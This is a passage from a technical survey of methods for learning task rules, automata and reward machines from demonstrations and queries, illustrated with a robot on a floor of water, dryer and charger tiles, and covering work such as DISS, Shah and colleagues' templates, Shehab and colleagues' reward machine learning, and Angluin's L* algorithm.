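The true rule makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as probable as the runner-up, despite the failed run. Two of the true rule's three parts score worse than random movement by themselves, because the score depends on the whole route. Someone who only wanted to avoid lava, for example, would have no reason to head for a charger. An algorithm that built up a rule one requirement at a time could therefore easily go wrong.

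A separate test used only one demonstration, the failed attempt that opens the paper. Under the earlier formula, a failed run always counts against the rule, because (1 − p)/(1 − q) is below 1 whenever the demonstrator does better than chance. That formula ranked the true task below both of its parts, and all three below random movement. Under the causal model, which uses the choices made before the failure, the run was more than three times as likely given the true task as given either part or random movement. This is modest evidence, but it comes from a single failed run.

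The paper does not specify which candidate rules to score or what prior probability to give each, though it says good priors are essential for avoiding rules that overfit the demonstrations.

### Building the candidates from templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, limit the candidates to rules that join clauses of three kinds:

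- G a: a condition always holds, such as keeping clear of an obstacle
- c → F a: a subtask is eventually complete, if the situation calls for it
- c → (¬b U a): subtask b isn't complete until subtask a is, if the situation calls for a

They then give every such rule a prior, its probability before any demonstrations. Each possible clause of the first two kinds has an 80% chance of being in the rule. The researchers tried three priors for the order of the subtasks. One puts them all in one fixed sequence, another divides them into several independent sequences, and the last arranges them in trees, where each subtask must come before everything that branches from it. The tree prior favours long chains of subtasks.

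For the likelihood, the researchers treat each of a rule's N clauses as equally likely to be true or false. Only one of the 2^N combinations satisfies the whole rule, so each demonstration that satisfies it contributes a factor of 2^N. They note that this matches the maximum-entropy formula for a nearly perfect demonstrator if each clause has an even chance of holding under random behaviour.

This avoids simulating random behaviour, but it treats all clauses alike. If a dryer fills the only doorway to the charger, the clause "no charger until a dryer" still doubles the likelihood with every run, although no other order is possible.

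Shah and colleagues compared this 2^N likelihood with a flat one that treats all consistent rules equally, which directly tests whether a demonstrator model helps. A simulated agent had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The flat likelihood favoured simple, uninformative rules that every demonstration satisfied. The 2^N likelihood recovered the complete rule better, and it concentrated on fewer candidates as demonstrations were added.

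The choice of prior also mattered. With 30 demonstrations, the tree prior still hadn't recovered all the orderings, while the prior with independent sequences recovered the exact rule. When the true rule had no orderings, the tree prior produced more false orderings, though with ten or more demonstrations the true rule ranked first under both priors.

### Setting a table

The researchers also tested the method on people setting a dinner table. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight items: two plates, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. A motion-capture system tracked the items and the participants' wrists. The true rule had three parts:

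- the wrists never come too close to a centrepiece
- every item that the meal calls for ends up in its place
- the large plate goes down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl

With the prior that uses independent sequences, the true rule was among the five most probable candidates in every case. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule had one extra clause requiring the fork to be placed before the spoon. Participants broke that order in only four of the 71 demonstrations, so the method seems to have turned a common habit into a requirement.

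Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true rules, measured as the number of clauses the two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. The true rule has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the items and three for the orderings, including the large plate before the bowl. An inferred rule with all 12 clauses and one false one would therefore still have a similarity of 12/13, or 92%.

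A robot that obeys extra orderings still sets the table correctly, so the researchers consider them harmless. But an observer who used the same rule to judge other people would reject anyone who put the spoon down first.

Something similar happened with 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had assessed. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The rule learned for this objective also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither was necessary, but both often happened in exercises that met the objective.

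### Automata from one or two demonstrations

Templates keep the search manageable by excluding most rules. The teacher's rule doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' templates, because a robot that has dried off can get wet again. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search the whole class of automata instead. The class is infinite and scoring each member is slow, so they use the demonstrations to choose which automata to score.

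The method, abbreviated DISS, invents the rejected traces that the teacher never supplied.

1. Choose a small automaton that fits the labelled traces collected so far. At first there are none.
2. Use a causal-entropy planner to predict how a person with that rule would act, and find the points where the demonstration is surprising.
3. Pick a likely alternative run that leaves the demonstration at one of these points, and reverse the label that the automaton gives it. If the person passed up an attractive run, the label becomes "rejected".
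4. Add this run to the collection and repeat, returning from time to time to one of the best collections found earlier.

Suppose the current candidate rule is "avoid lava and reach a charger". In the demonstration, the wind pushes the robot into water, and the robot then detours across a dryer. Someone following the candidate rule would probably have driven straight to the charger. The algorithm labels that direct run as rejected, so the next automaton must reject it and accept the route over the dryer. The problem then becomes learning from labelled traces, which state merging and satisfiability solvers can already do, but the labels are guesses that later rounds can drop.

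DISS looks for the automaton that minimises

size + surprise,

where size is the number of bits needed to describe the automaton and surprise is the negative log probability of the demonstrations under it. Horning's method for grammars balances the same two quantities. The penalty for size stops the learner from returning a rule that accepts only the demonstrated runs.

In one experiment, the learner had two complete, unlabeled demonstrations, one straight to the charger and the other through water and a dryer. It learned that the robot must visit a dryer between water and a charger, and that touching lava fails the task whatever the robot does afterward. It learned the lava rule after about 15 rounds. In the other experiment, the learner had a single unfinished demonstration, but it considered only automata that required the robot to avoid lava and reach a charger. It found a probable automaton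 in fewer than six rounds. In both experiments, it did better than a search through automata in order of size and a version of itself that chose the departure points at random.

One or two demonstrations were enough because the learner had a lot of other information:

- the layout of the floor, the colour of every tile and the probability of wind
- a planner that could predict how a person with any candidate rule would act within 15 steps
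- a fixed rationality coefficient of 10, although assuming a success rate of about 80% gave nearly identical results
- a preference for small automata
- traces without plain floor and with repeated colours merged, which favours rules that don't count steps
- two of the three requirements, in the experiment with one demonstration

The learned automata still differed from the true one in what they allowed after a visit to one of the tiles. On that floor and with that time limit, the tile was effectively a dead end, so the learned and true rules predicted the same behaviour. The researchers conclude that demonstrations alone cannot distinguish two tasks that lead to closely matching behaviour. Both experiments used the same task on the same small grid, so they show that the search can work but not how often it would.

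### How optimal the person has to be

A maximum-entropy demonstrator sometimes makes poor choices. Some other methods assume instead that the demonstrator minimises a quantity, such as distance, among the runs her rule accepts. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) work out which formulas the observer can rule out as this assumption becomes stronger.

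| Assumption | Formulas that remain |
|---|---|
| Feasibility: she picks any plan that her rule accepts and carries it out efficiently | All that accept the demonstrations, including "true" |
| Spec-optimality: she also never visits or avoids a place at extra cost unless her rule requires it | Those under which every costly visit or detour was necessary |
| Global optimality: no run that her rule accepts would have cost less | Those under which the demonstrations are the cheapest runs possible |

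Chou and colleagues prove that each set contains the one below it. Spec-optimality has degrees, which depend on how many facts about the run the observer imagines changing at once. Higher degrees leave fewer formulas.

People rarely act perfectly, so the method allows the demonstration to cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the lowest-cost run that satisfies the rule. Any run that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must break the rule. The algorithm proposes a short formula and plans a low-cost run that satisfies it. If the run's cost is below this limit, the algorithm adds the run to the rejected traces and tries again. Like DISS, it gets its rejected traces from runs the person could have chosen, but here the cost bound guarantees that those runs break the rule.

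What the observer learns can depend on δ. Suppose the teacher's robot gets wet and takes nine steps to reach a charger, passing through a dryer on the way, when a direct route would take six. If δ is 0.2, any route shorter than 7.5 steps must be unacceptable, which rules out the direct one. If δ is 0.7, the limit drops to about 5.3 steps, so the direct route could be acceptable and the teacher's detour just inefficient. The observer can therefore infer a rule against charging while wet only in the first case.

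Even when a demonstration is perfectly optimal, more than one formula can explain it. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a robot had to pick up a mug, then visit a coffee machine, then go to a goal. On the first map, the learned formula didn't require coffee before the goal, because the shortest route visited them in that order anyway. The rules with and without that requirement led to the same behaviour on that map, as with policy-equivalent reward machines. When the researchers added a demonstration from another map, where the robot had to double back for coffee before going to the goal, the algorithm recovered the missing order.

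They also recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality for a robot arm that had to press a tap button, grasp a cup and deliver it without spilling. They set δ to 0.7. The first two formulas let the arm grasp the cup before pressing the button, and more efficient runs that did this ruled them out. The third formula was correct.

Both demonstrations also passed through a region that was irrelevant to the task. An invariant miner could have reported visiting that region as a property that always held. The region didn't appear in the learned formula, partly because visiting it took no extra effort and so needed no explanation.

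Assuming that the teacher acts optimally therefore keeps the observer from mistaking some habits for requirements, but only habits that involve little or no detour. If the dryer is on her shortest route, the observer won't infer that she must cross it. But if she drives ten steps out of her way to cross it out of habit, the observer will infer that crossing it is required.

An incomplete cost function, such as one that omits the extra ten minutes for charging a wet robot, leads to the same mistake. Chou and colleagues can also learn the weights in the cost function. From four demonstrations of a simulated quadrotor surveying a building, they recovered both the rule and the weights exactly. The observer still has to know which costs might matter and how close the person comes to minimising them. There is also a general argument that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her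 irrationality.

### Showing and doing

All these models describe someone who is trying to complete the task. A teacher may also want the observer to understand the task, which can change what she does.

Mark Ho and colleagues tested this in *Showing versus Doing: Teaching by Demonstration* (2016). Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal, and each colour could be safe or carry a penalty. Some participants only had to do the task, while others had to show a watching learner which colours were safe. Those only doing the task tended to take an efficient route. Those showing it were more likely to detour onto safe colours, which didn't help them reach the goal but was informative for the learner. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, built on the assumption that people were only doing the task, also learned more accurate rewards from the routes of those who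 were showing it.

That last result may depend on which candidate rules the learner could choose from. In this experiment, the learner only had to work out whether each colour was safe or costly, so a detour over purple tiles could only suggest that purple was safe. If the candidates had included "visit a purple tile before the goal", an observer who assumed the demonstrator was acting optimally would have had good reason to choose it.

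A learner can instead assume that the person is teaching. If she never shows a behavior, that is then evidence that it is forbidden, because a good teacher would have shown it if it were allowed. Ordinary demonstrations lack this evidence when the observer has to choose between rule A, which allows charging while wet, and rule B, which forbids it.

Suppose a person with rule A charges while wet in 10% of runs when she is just working, and in 80% when she is teaching, to show that it's allowed. A person with rule B always charges dry. The observer sees three runs, and the person charges dry in all of them.

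| The observer assumes that she is | Probability of three dry runs under A | Under B | Odds in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just working | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 1 | About 1.4 to 1 |
| Teaching | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 1 | 125 to 1 |

If she is teaching rule B, an observer who assumes she is just working learns slowly but is not misled. If she has rule A and is just working, she produces three dry runs 73% of the time, and an observer who assumes she is teaching will then be nearly certain of the wrong rule.

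Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan prove a general version of this asymmetry in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They treat learning as a game in which the person and the robot both want the robot to do well. A literal person just does the task, and a literal robot responds in the best way to such a person. A pedagogic person chooses the best demonstrations for a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot responds in the best way to a pedagogic person. The four possible pairs then rank as follows, from worst to best:

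1. a literal person with a pedagogic robot
2. a literal person with a literal robot
3. a pedagogic person with a literal robot
4. a pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot

Each step follows from the definitions. The second pair does at least as well as the first because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The third does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic person chooses her demonstrations to suit the literal robot. The fourth does at least as well as the third because the pedagogic robot is the best response to her. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal therefore misses a possible gain, while one that wrongly assumes she is pedagogic does worse than if it had taken her literally.

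The theorem assumes that a pedagogic person teaches exactly as the model predicts. Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on the human data from Ho and colleagues, and the literal robot did better even with people who were trying to teach. Real teachers apparently differ enough from the model that assuming they are teaching gives the robot no advantage.

The literal assumption is therefore the safer default for an observer who has found a log of the teacher's runs. If he can speak to her before she starts, he can ask her to include runs that show what her rule permits, such as one with charging while wet, if she doesn't mind that.

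## Finding out what the surroundings hide

Suppose the tile floor is a single row of four tiles: water, plain floor, a dryer and a charger, in that order. The robot starts on the plain tile and moves one tile left or right at a time. It has to cross the dryer to get from the water to the charger. A teacher who forbids charging while wet and a teacher who doesn't mind it will therefore give the same demonstrations, however many the observer collects. Mistakes and wind don't reveal the difference either, since no run on this floor can put a wet robot on the charger.

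The observer can work this out from a map of the floor before watching anyone.

### Rules that differ only on impossible runs

A trace is feasible in an environment if some sequence of moves there produces it. Roy and Huang call two rules equivalent relative to an environment when they agree about every feasible trace. Let L(E) be the set of feasible traces in environment E, and let L(φ) and L(ψ) be the sets of traces that the rules φ and ψ accept. The rules are equivalent relative to E when

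L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

where △ collects the traces that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Rules that accept the same traces are equivalent relative to every environment. The converse fails, because two rules may differ only on traces that a particular environment makes impossible.

One of their examples comes from Taxi, a standard simulated task in which a taxi picks up a passenger and takes him to his destination. If p stands for the pickup and g for the delivery, the rules "eventually deliver", F g, and "pick up, then deliver", F(p ∧ F g), agree on every feasible trace, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. But if a robot started its shift with a parcel already loaded and delivered it without a pickup, the first rule would accept the run and the second would reject it.

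The surroundings can hide many differences between rules. In Roy and Huang's query experiments, the learner discarded about 310 rival formulas per run in the simulated environments because they were equivalent to its current guess. It discarded about 14 per run when any trace was possible, though the target rules were different.

A program can decide whether two rules are equivalent relative to an environment by searching through combinations of a place and a state of each rule's automaton. On the row of four tiles, rule A is "avoid lava and reach a charger", and rule B adds the ban on charging while wet. The rules can differ only when the robot is wet, so the search can track the tile and whether the robot is wet.

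1. From (floor, dry), the robot can reach (water, wet) or (dryer, dry).
2. From (water, wet), it can only go back to the plain tile, which gives (floor, wet).
3. From (floor, wet), it can return to (water, wet) or go on to (dryer, dry).
4. From (dryer, dry), it can return to (floor, dry) or reach (charger, dry).
5. From (charger, dry), it can only return to (dryer, dry).

The search ends after five combinations because there are no more to find, and none of them is (charger, wet). This proves that A and B agree on runs of every length. With a second charger on the far side of the water, the same search would reach (charger, wet) in two moves and return the distinguishing trace "floor, water, charger".

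Sampling random runs can't replace the full search, because a sample may miss the runs that reveal an error. In Roy and Huang's tests, 300 random runs exposed only 21 of 135 formulas that were wrong for their environment.

If two rules are equivalent relative to a floor, neither demonstrations nor the teacher's verdicts on runs performed there can tell them apart. She could still judge "water, charger" as an imaginary run.

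### Learning from what a person does next

Demonstrations only show what a person chooses to do, so they can also fail to distinguish two rules that disagree about a feasible run. Shehab and colleagues worked out how much those choices reveal about a reward machine.

A second floor is shaped like a cross. The middle and south tiles are plain, the west tile has water, the east tile has a dryer and the north tile has a charger. The teacher has rule B. From the middle tile, she sends the robot north to the charger when it is dry and east to the dryer when it is wet. Since she makes different choices in the same place, her task must depend on something that happened earlier.

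In the paper's setting, the observer knows the map, the probable results of every action, the single label attached to each place, and an upper bound on the number of states in the reward machine. He doesn't see the rewards or the machine's current state. The demonstrator knows the machine's state and follows the best maximum-entropy policy, so she has some chance of choosing any available action.

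The observer summarises her behaviour as a prefix tree policy,

π(a | s, σ),

which is the probability that she chooses action a at place s after the sequence of labels σ. Her choice really depends on s and the state that σ leads to, but σ is what the observer can see. The depth of a prefix tree policy is the length of the longest label sequence it covers. In these terms, two reward machines are policy-equivalent when their best policies give the same prefix tree policy at every depth. For machines with only one state, this is the usual notion of equivalence in inverse reinforcement learning.

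A short lemma shows how the demonstrator's behaviour constrains the machine. If she acts differently at the same place after σ than after σ′, then σ and σ′ must lead to different states, because her policy depends only on her place and the machine's state. On the cross, the sequences "floor, floor" and "floor, floor, water, floor" both end on the middle tile. The demonstrator acts differently after each, so the machine needs separate states for dry and wet.

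The learning algorithm works as follows.

1. List every pair of label sequences after which the demonstrator acts differently at the same place.
2. Give a satisfiability solver one true-or-false variable for each possible transition, such as "label k leads from state i to state j".
3. Require every state to have exactly one transition for each label, and require the two sequences in each listed pair to end in different states.
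4. Look for a solution with one state, then two, and so on until one exists.
5. Use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards for the machine's transitions that make the observed policy the best one.

Shehab and colleagues call the listed pairs negative examples. Each pair shows only that its two histories require different behaviour, and neither run has to be unacceptable. One pair is enough to exclude the one-state machine.

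If the observer knows that the time spent on a subtask doesn't matter, he can also assume that repeating a label has no further effect. He can then drop pairs that differ from shorter ones only by repeated labels. In one task, this reduced the list from 168,341 pairs to 7,264.

### How much history is enough

A longer history might always reveal a new difference in behaviour, so it isn't obvious that the observer can ever stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that he can. Let |S| be the number of places and u_max the bound on the number of machine states. If the observer knows the prefix tree policy to depth

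|S| × u_max²,

the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof runs the true machine and the learned machine side by side on the same map. At each step it records the place and the state of each machine. There are at most |S| × u_max² such combinations.

1. Suppose the learned machine satisfies every constraint up to that depth but fails on a longer pair, σ and σ′. The demonstrator acts differently after the two sequences at some place, but the learned machine ends in the same state after both.
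2. If σ is longer than |S| × u_max², some combination occurs twice along the way. Cut out everything between the two occurrences. The shortened run is still possible and ends in the same combination as before.
3. Repeat this until the sequence is no longer than the bound, and do the same for σ′.
4. The shortened sequences still end at the same place and in the same states of both machines. The demonstrator therefore still acts differently after them, and the learned machine still ends in one state.
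5. But this shorter pair was already on the solver's list, so the learned machine would have violated a constraint. This contradicts the assumption in step 1.

The bound is for the worst case and can be far larger than necessary. In the paper's patrol task, a robot on a grid of 16 cells visits rooms A, B, C and D in order, and the reward machine has four states. The theorem's bound is a depth of 16 × 4² = 256, but a depth of 6 was enough. At that depth the solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their three non-initial states.

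Listing every solution in this way gives the observer a practical test for when to stop. The true machine satisfies all the constraints at every depth, so it is always on the list as long as the solver may use enough states. If all the machines on the list are policy-equivalent, the observer can stop and choose any of them.

The layout also affects the depth needed. In a second version of the patrol task, a hallway connects the rooms on a grid of nine cells. The theoretical bound falls to 9 × 4² = 144, but the shortest label sequence that leads to the machine's last state grows from "A, B, C" to "A, H, B, H, C" because the robot passes through the hallway between rooms. Shehab and colleagues used a depth of 9 and again recovered the machine up to renaming.

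The theorem assumes the observer knows the exact probability of every choice after every feasible history up to the required depth, including histories that an efficient person would rarely produce. A maximum-entropy demonstrator eventually produces them all because she sometimes acts inefficiently. But on the cross, a teacher who always takes the shortest route from the south tile never touches the water, so the observer never sees what she does with a wet robot. The published version of the work, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the results to demonstrations from an optimal policy and adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

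### What the smallest machine leaves out

In the earlier block-stacking task, where the robot must avoid d on its way from a to b, the true machine has four states: the start, the state after a, success and failure. The best policy is the same in success and failure, so no pair of histories can force the solver to separate those two states, even with a deeper prefix tree policy.

The behaviour requires only three states. With four allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 machines because it could use the spare state in many ways. With three, it found a single machine up to renaming, and that machine has one state for both endings.

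It therefore does not record whether the robot succeeded. Let I stand for any other arrangement of the blocks. The histories "a, I, b" and "a, I, d, b" end in the same state, although the first is a success and the second a failure.

The machine can still lead to the right behaviour by rewarding the robot as it enters the shared state. Shehab and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step from success onwards is worth 10 in total. The robot has the same incentive to avoid d if it instead gets a single reward of 10 for reaching b or 0.2 for reaching d, and no reward afterwards. This machine is enough for someone who only wants the robot to stack blocks. But a supervisor who used its final state to judge finished runs would count failures as successes.

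This example also shows a danger in stopping when only one machine is left. The three-state machine was unique up to renaming, but the true machine has four states, so it was not among the candidates. The observer should count the solutions using his full bound on the number of states, not just the smallest number that works. To recover the missing distinction, he needs a setting in which success and failure require different actions. For example, the robot might have to take the blocks apart and start again after passing through d.

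### When the relevant facts are also unknown

So far the observer has known which tiles are water, dryers and chargers. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this assumption. Here the observer sees only the robot's positions and actions, and has to learn both which positions share a label and how the labels change the machine's state.

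The method again looks for differences in behaviour at the same place, but it compares histories of positions instead of histories of labels. The solver has extra variables that assign one label to each position. A depth of |S| × u_max² is still sufficient, and the proof removes loops in the same way. The observer doesn't need to know how many labels there are, because having more labels than positions would serve no purpose.

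In one test, a warehouse robot on a grid of 16 cells went back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. With a depth of 9, the solver returned 12 solutions that differed only in their names for states and labels. Each solution assigned one label to the pickup point, another to the drop-off point, a third to the danger zone and a fourth to all the other cells.

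The problem is harder when the observer doesn't know the labels. In the patrol task, a depth of 6 was enough when the observer knew which cells belonged to which room. Without that knowledge, 1,152 solutions remained at the same depth. At depth 9, 36 remained, the product of six ways to rename the states and six ways to rename the labels. There were about 414 million pairs of histories at that depth, which would take about 25 gigabytes to store, so the researchers gave the solver only a sample.

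They also tried an algorithm that chooses the histories more carefully. It looks for a pair that about half of the remaining machines send to a single state and the other half to two different states, then finds out how the demonstrator acts after each history. If she acts differently, the algorithm eliminates the machines that sent both to a single state. In 29 of 30 trials on the patrol task, this left only the 36 correct solutions by depth 13, using about 292,000 pairs. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 solutions.

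The learned labels apply only to one map. On the tile floor, the observer might discover that three particular tiles matter in the same way, but he wouldn't learn that they matter because they are wet. He also couldn't use the method to label the tiles of a different floor. The theorem again assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, and Shehab and colleagues describe the framework as a foundation, not yet a complete practical solution.

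### Evidence that never moves

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, show when an observer who gives each candidate a probability can't come to favour the right one, however much data there is. They compare two given models of how an environment responds to actions, using data collected under a fixed policy. Each model is an automaton that reads the actions and observations so far and gives a probability for each possible next observation.

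Let w and w′ be the probabilities that the observer gives models M and M′ in advance. For a history h of actions and observations, let L(h) and L′(h) be the probabilities that the models give its observations, taking the actions as given. Suppose the two are equal for every history the policy can produce. Then for any history the models consider possible,

w L(h) / (w′ L′(h)) = w / w′,

because the equal factors cancel. That is the whole proof. The odds after a million observations are the same as the odds before the first. An observer who watches only the odds can't tell this from slow learning.

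A policy can visit every state of the true model and still have the problem, as in Murjani and Patel's T-maze. There, an agent first sees a cue, which is left or right with equal probability, and can then either wait or run.

| Action after the cue | Cue model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | left or right, with equal probability | left or right, with equal probability |
| Run | the original cue, with certainty | left or right, with equal probability |

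The cue model has one state that records "left" and one that records "right". An agent that always waits reaches each half the time, so over many episodes it visits every state. It still learns nothing about which model is true, because the models differ only in what happens after the action "run". A single episode in which the agent sees "left", runs, and then sees "right" would refute the cue model.

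Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that checks for this problem before anyone analyses the data.

1. Start with the initial states of the two models as a pair.
2. For each action the policy uses, compare the probabilities that the models give to the next observation. If they differ, stop and report the pair and the action.
3. Otherwise, follow each possible observation to the next pair of states, and repeat until there are no new pairs.

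If the search ends without finding a difference, no amount of data from that policy can separate the models. The observer can then repeat the search with the actions that the policy avoided. The first difference found identifies the missing experiment, which on the T-maze is to run after seeing a cue. The search takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of state pairs, actions and observations, however long the histories are. The algorithm agreed with an exhaustive comparison of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models tested, and it checked about a million state pairs in 4.65 seconds.

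This simple version assumes that the policy uses the same set of actions after every history, but people's policies often don't. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. Her records include the route and many late deliveries, but never a shipment on the route just after a late one, so they can't be used to test her belief that lateness persists. To handle a policy like hers, the search must also track which actions she would consider at each point, which is possible if a finite automaton can compute them from the history.

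Random exploration works well in place of a designed experiment only when the experiment needed is short. In four small test environments, where it took two to four steps, the two methods did about equally well. Random exploration did much worse when the decisive experiment was at the end of a corridor, eight steps from the start. After 25 random runs, the data favoured the true model by a factor of about 2.5 on (geometric) average, compared with about 10¹⁵ after 25 designed runs.

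### From models of the environment to rules

Murjani and Patel treat the policy as fixed and the environment as uncertain. An observer of the teacher has the opposite problem, since he knows the floor and wants to learn what guides her choices. His main evidence is the probabilities of her actions, which Murjani and Patel's likelihood leaves out, so he can't apply their theorem to rules without changing it.

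The cancellation does carry over. If the demonstrator model gives each possible demonstration the same probability under both rules, no demonstration can change the odds between them. This is true of rules A and B on the row of four tiles. It is also true on the cross if the robot always starts on the south tile and the teacher always takes the shortest route her rule accepts, because the demonstration is then "floor, floor, charger" under either rule.

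A maximum-entropy teacher on the cross would provide some evidence even from the south tile. Stepping into the water would force her to take a detour under rule B but not under rule A, so she would do it slightly less often under B. Her choices would therefore shift the odds, though perhaps very slowly.

The search also works here, with two changes. It goes through combinations of one place and one state from each of the two rules, and at each combination it compares the actions the demonstrator model predicts. If the predictions agree at every combination the demonstrations can reach, the demonstrations can't separate the rules. There are at most |S| × u_max² combinations, the same number as in the depth theorem, because in both arguments two machines run side by side on one map.

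Murjani and Patel's check does apply directly if the observer can see the rewards and they take finitely many values, but most demonstrations don't include a reward signal. Suppose the teacher presses a button whenever the robot earns a point. The observer can treat the button as part of what he observes, and two reward machines on the same floor then become two models in Murjani and Patel's sense.

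### The check to run before collecting more data

Before asking for more demonstrations, the observer can take the two rules in dispute and a map of the floor, and proceed as follows.

1. Search for a feasible run that one rule accepts and the other rejects. If there isn't one, nothing the robot does on this floor will help. Change the floor, or keep either rule if the robot will never work anywhere else.
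2. If there is one, predict the teacher's choices under each rule from the starting positions he plans to use. If the predictions differ somewhere the robot is likely to go, collect the demonstrations.
3. If they don't differ, extend the search to other starting positions and to moves the teacher wouldn't normally make. The nearest combination at which the predictions differ is the situation to set up.

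| Floor and starting tile | Feasible run that separates A from B | Predicted demonstrations | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, plain tile | None | The same | Add a charger beyond the water |
| Cross, south tile | "floor, floor, water, floor, charger" | The same for a teacher who takes the shortest route | Start the robot on the water, or ask for her verdict on the run |
| Cross, water tile | "water, floor, charger" | Different on the middle tile | Collect a demonstration |

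In the last case, one demonstration is enough to tell the rules apart if the teacher always takes the shortest acceptable route. Under rule A she drives "water, floor, charger", and under rule B she drives "water, floor, dryer, floor, charger". The observer would have learned less from even a thousand demonstrations from the south tile.

The first step relies only on the map, but the other two also rely on the demonstrator model. If the teacher crosses the dryer out of habit, she may take the longer route under rule A as well. The check also covers only the rules the observer has written down. With ten candidates, he can run it on all 45 pairs. Murjani and Patel leave open how to answer the same question for a whole class of models whose members nobody has listed.

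## Learning an automaton exactly by asking questions

An observer who can ask the right questions doesn't need a list of candidate rules. Dana Angluin's algorithm L* (1987) finds any rule that a finite automaton can express, with no bound on its size given in advance. The teacher must correctly answer two kinds of question:

- a membership query asks whether one given trace is acceptable
- an equivalence query asks whether a given automaton is the right rule, and if it isn't, she supplies a counterexample, which is a trace that the automaton misclassifies

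Angluin called someone who can answer both kinds of question a minimally adequate teacher. The number of questions is polynomial in the number of states of the smallest automaton for the rule and the length of the longest counterexample. Finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of labelled traces is NP-hard, so choosing the traces makes a big difference.

L* can also learn every LTLf rule, since each has an equivalent automaton. However, the automaton can be far larger than the formula, so a short formula may take many questions to learn.

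### A run on the teacher's rule

Suppose the teacher's only rule is not to charge while wet, and the floor has three kinds of tile: water (blue), dryers (brown) and chargers (yellow). The learner knows the three kinds of tile but doesn't know that wetness matters or that the automaton has three states.

It keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a history and each column for a continuation. A cell contains 1 if the teacher accepts the history followed by the continuation, and 0 if she rejects it. The upper rows are histories that may become states, and the lower rows extend them by one step. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) explains the two tests that a table must pass before the learner can turn it into an automaton:

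- The table is closed if every lower row matches an upper row, so that every transition leads to an existing state. If a lower row matches none, the learner moves it to the upper part.
- The table is consistent if two upper rows that match still match after the same tile is added to both histories, so that every transition has only one possible target. If they don't, the learner adds a column that shows the difference.

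The run goes as follows.

1. The learner asks about the empty trace, "water", "dryer" and "charger". The teacher accepts all four. Every row is the same, so the table passes both tests.
2. The first hypothesis therefore has one state and accepts everything. The learner asks whether it is right. The teacher says no and gives the counterexample "water, charger".
3. The learner adds "water" and "water, charger" to the upper rows and asks about their five other extensions. The table is closed but not consistent. The rows for the empty history and "water" match, but adding a charger to the first gives an acceptable trace and adding it to the second doesn't.
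4. The learner adds the column "charger", which takes seven more questions.

| History | Followed by nothing | Followed by a charger | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper rows** | | | |
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | dry |
| water | 1 | 0 | wet |
| water, charger | 0 | 0 | violated |
| **Lower rows** | | | |
| dryer | 1 | 1 | dry |
| charger | 1 | 1 | dry |
| water, water | 1 | 0 | wet |
| water, dryer | 1 | 1 | dry |
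| water, charger, water | 0 | 0 | violated |
| water, charger, dryer | 0 | 0 | violated |
| water, charger, charger | 0 | 0 | violated |

The table is now closed and consistent. Its three different rows become the states, and the lower rows give the transitions. For example, the row for "water, dryer" matches the row for the empty history, so a dryer leads from wet back to dry. The result is the teacher's automaton, so she answers yes to the second equivalence query. The names in the last column are only for the reader, since the learner uses only the patterns of 1s and 0s.

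The table has 20 cells but only 17 different traces, because three traces appear twice. The counterexample supplied one of the 17 labels, so the learner needed 16 membership queries. It also needed two equivalence queries.

These 17 traces are also a characteristic sample for this rule, built in the same way as the 29 traces for five kinds of tile. That construction required the true automaton, but L* finds the same traces without it.

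### Why rows can stand for states

Call two histories u and v equivalent if no continuation separates them, meaning that for every continuation z,

uz is acceptable exactly when vz is acceptable.

Two histories are equivalent if the teacher gives both the same verdict whatever the robot does next. "Water" is equivalent to "dryer, water, water" but not to "dryer", because the verdicts on "water" and "dryer" differ if the robot next reaches a charger. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the Myhill-Nerode theorem as the basis of L*. By this theorem, an automaton for a rule exists if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, and the smallest automaton has one state for each class.

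The learner can't try every continuation, so it tries only those in its columns. Two histories whose rows differ must belong to different states, but histories whose rows match may still differ on a continuation that the learner hasn't tried. The learner's automaton can therefore have too few states but never too many, whereas state merging starts with too many.

Every counterexample leads to at least one new state. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove this for a later version of L* by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. Suppose the teacher had rejected the first hypothesis with a longer counterexample, "charger, water, dryer, water, water, charger". The empty history represents the hypothesis's only state, so the learner can replace the first few steps of the counterexample with the empty history and ask about what remains.

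| Steps replaced | Remaining trace | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the whole counterexample | rejects |
| 3 | water, water, charger | rejects |
| 4 | water, charger | rejects |
| 5 | charger | accepts |
| 6 | (empty) | accepts |

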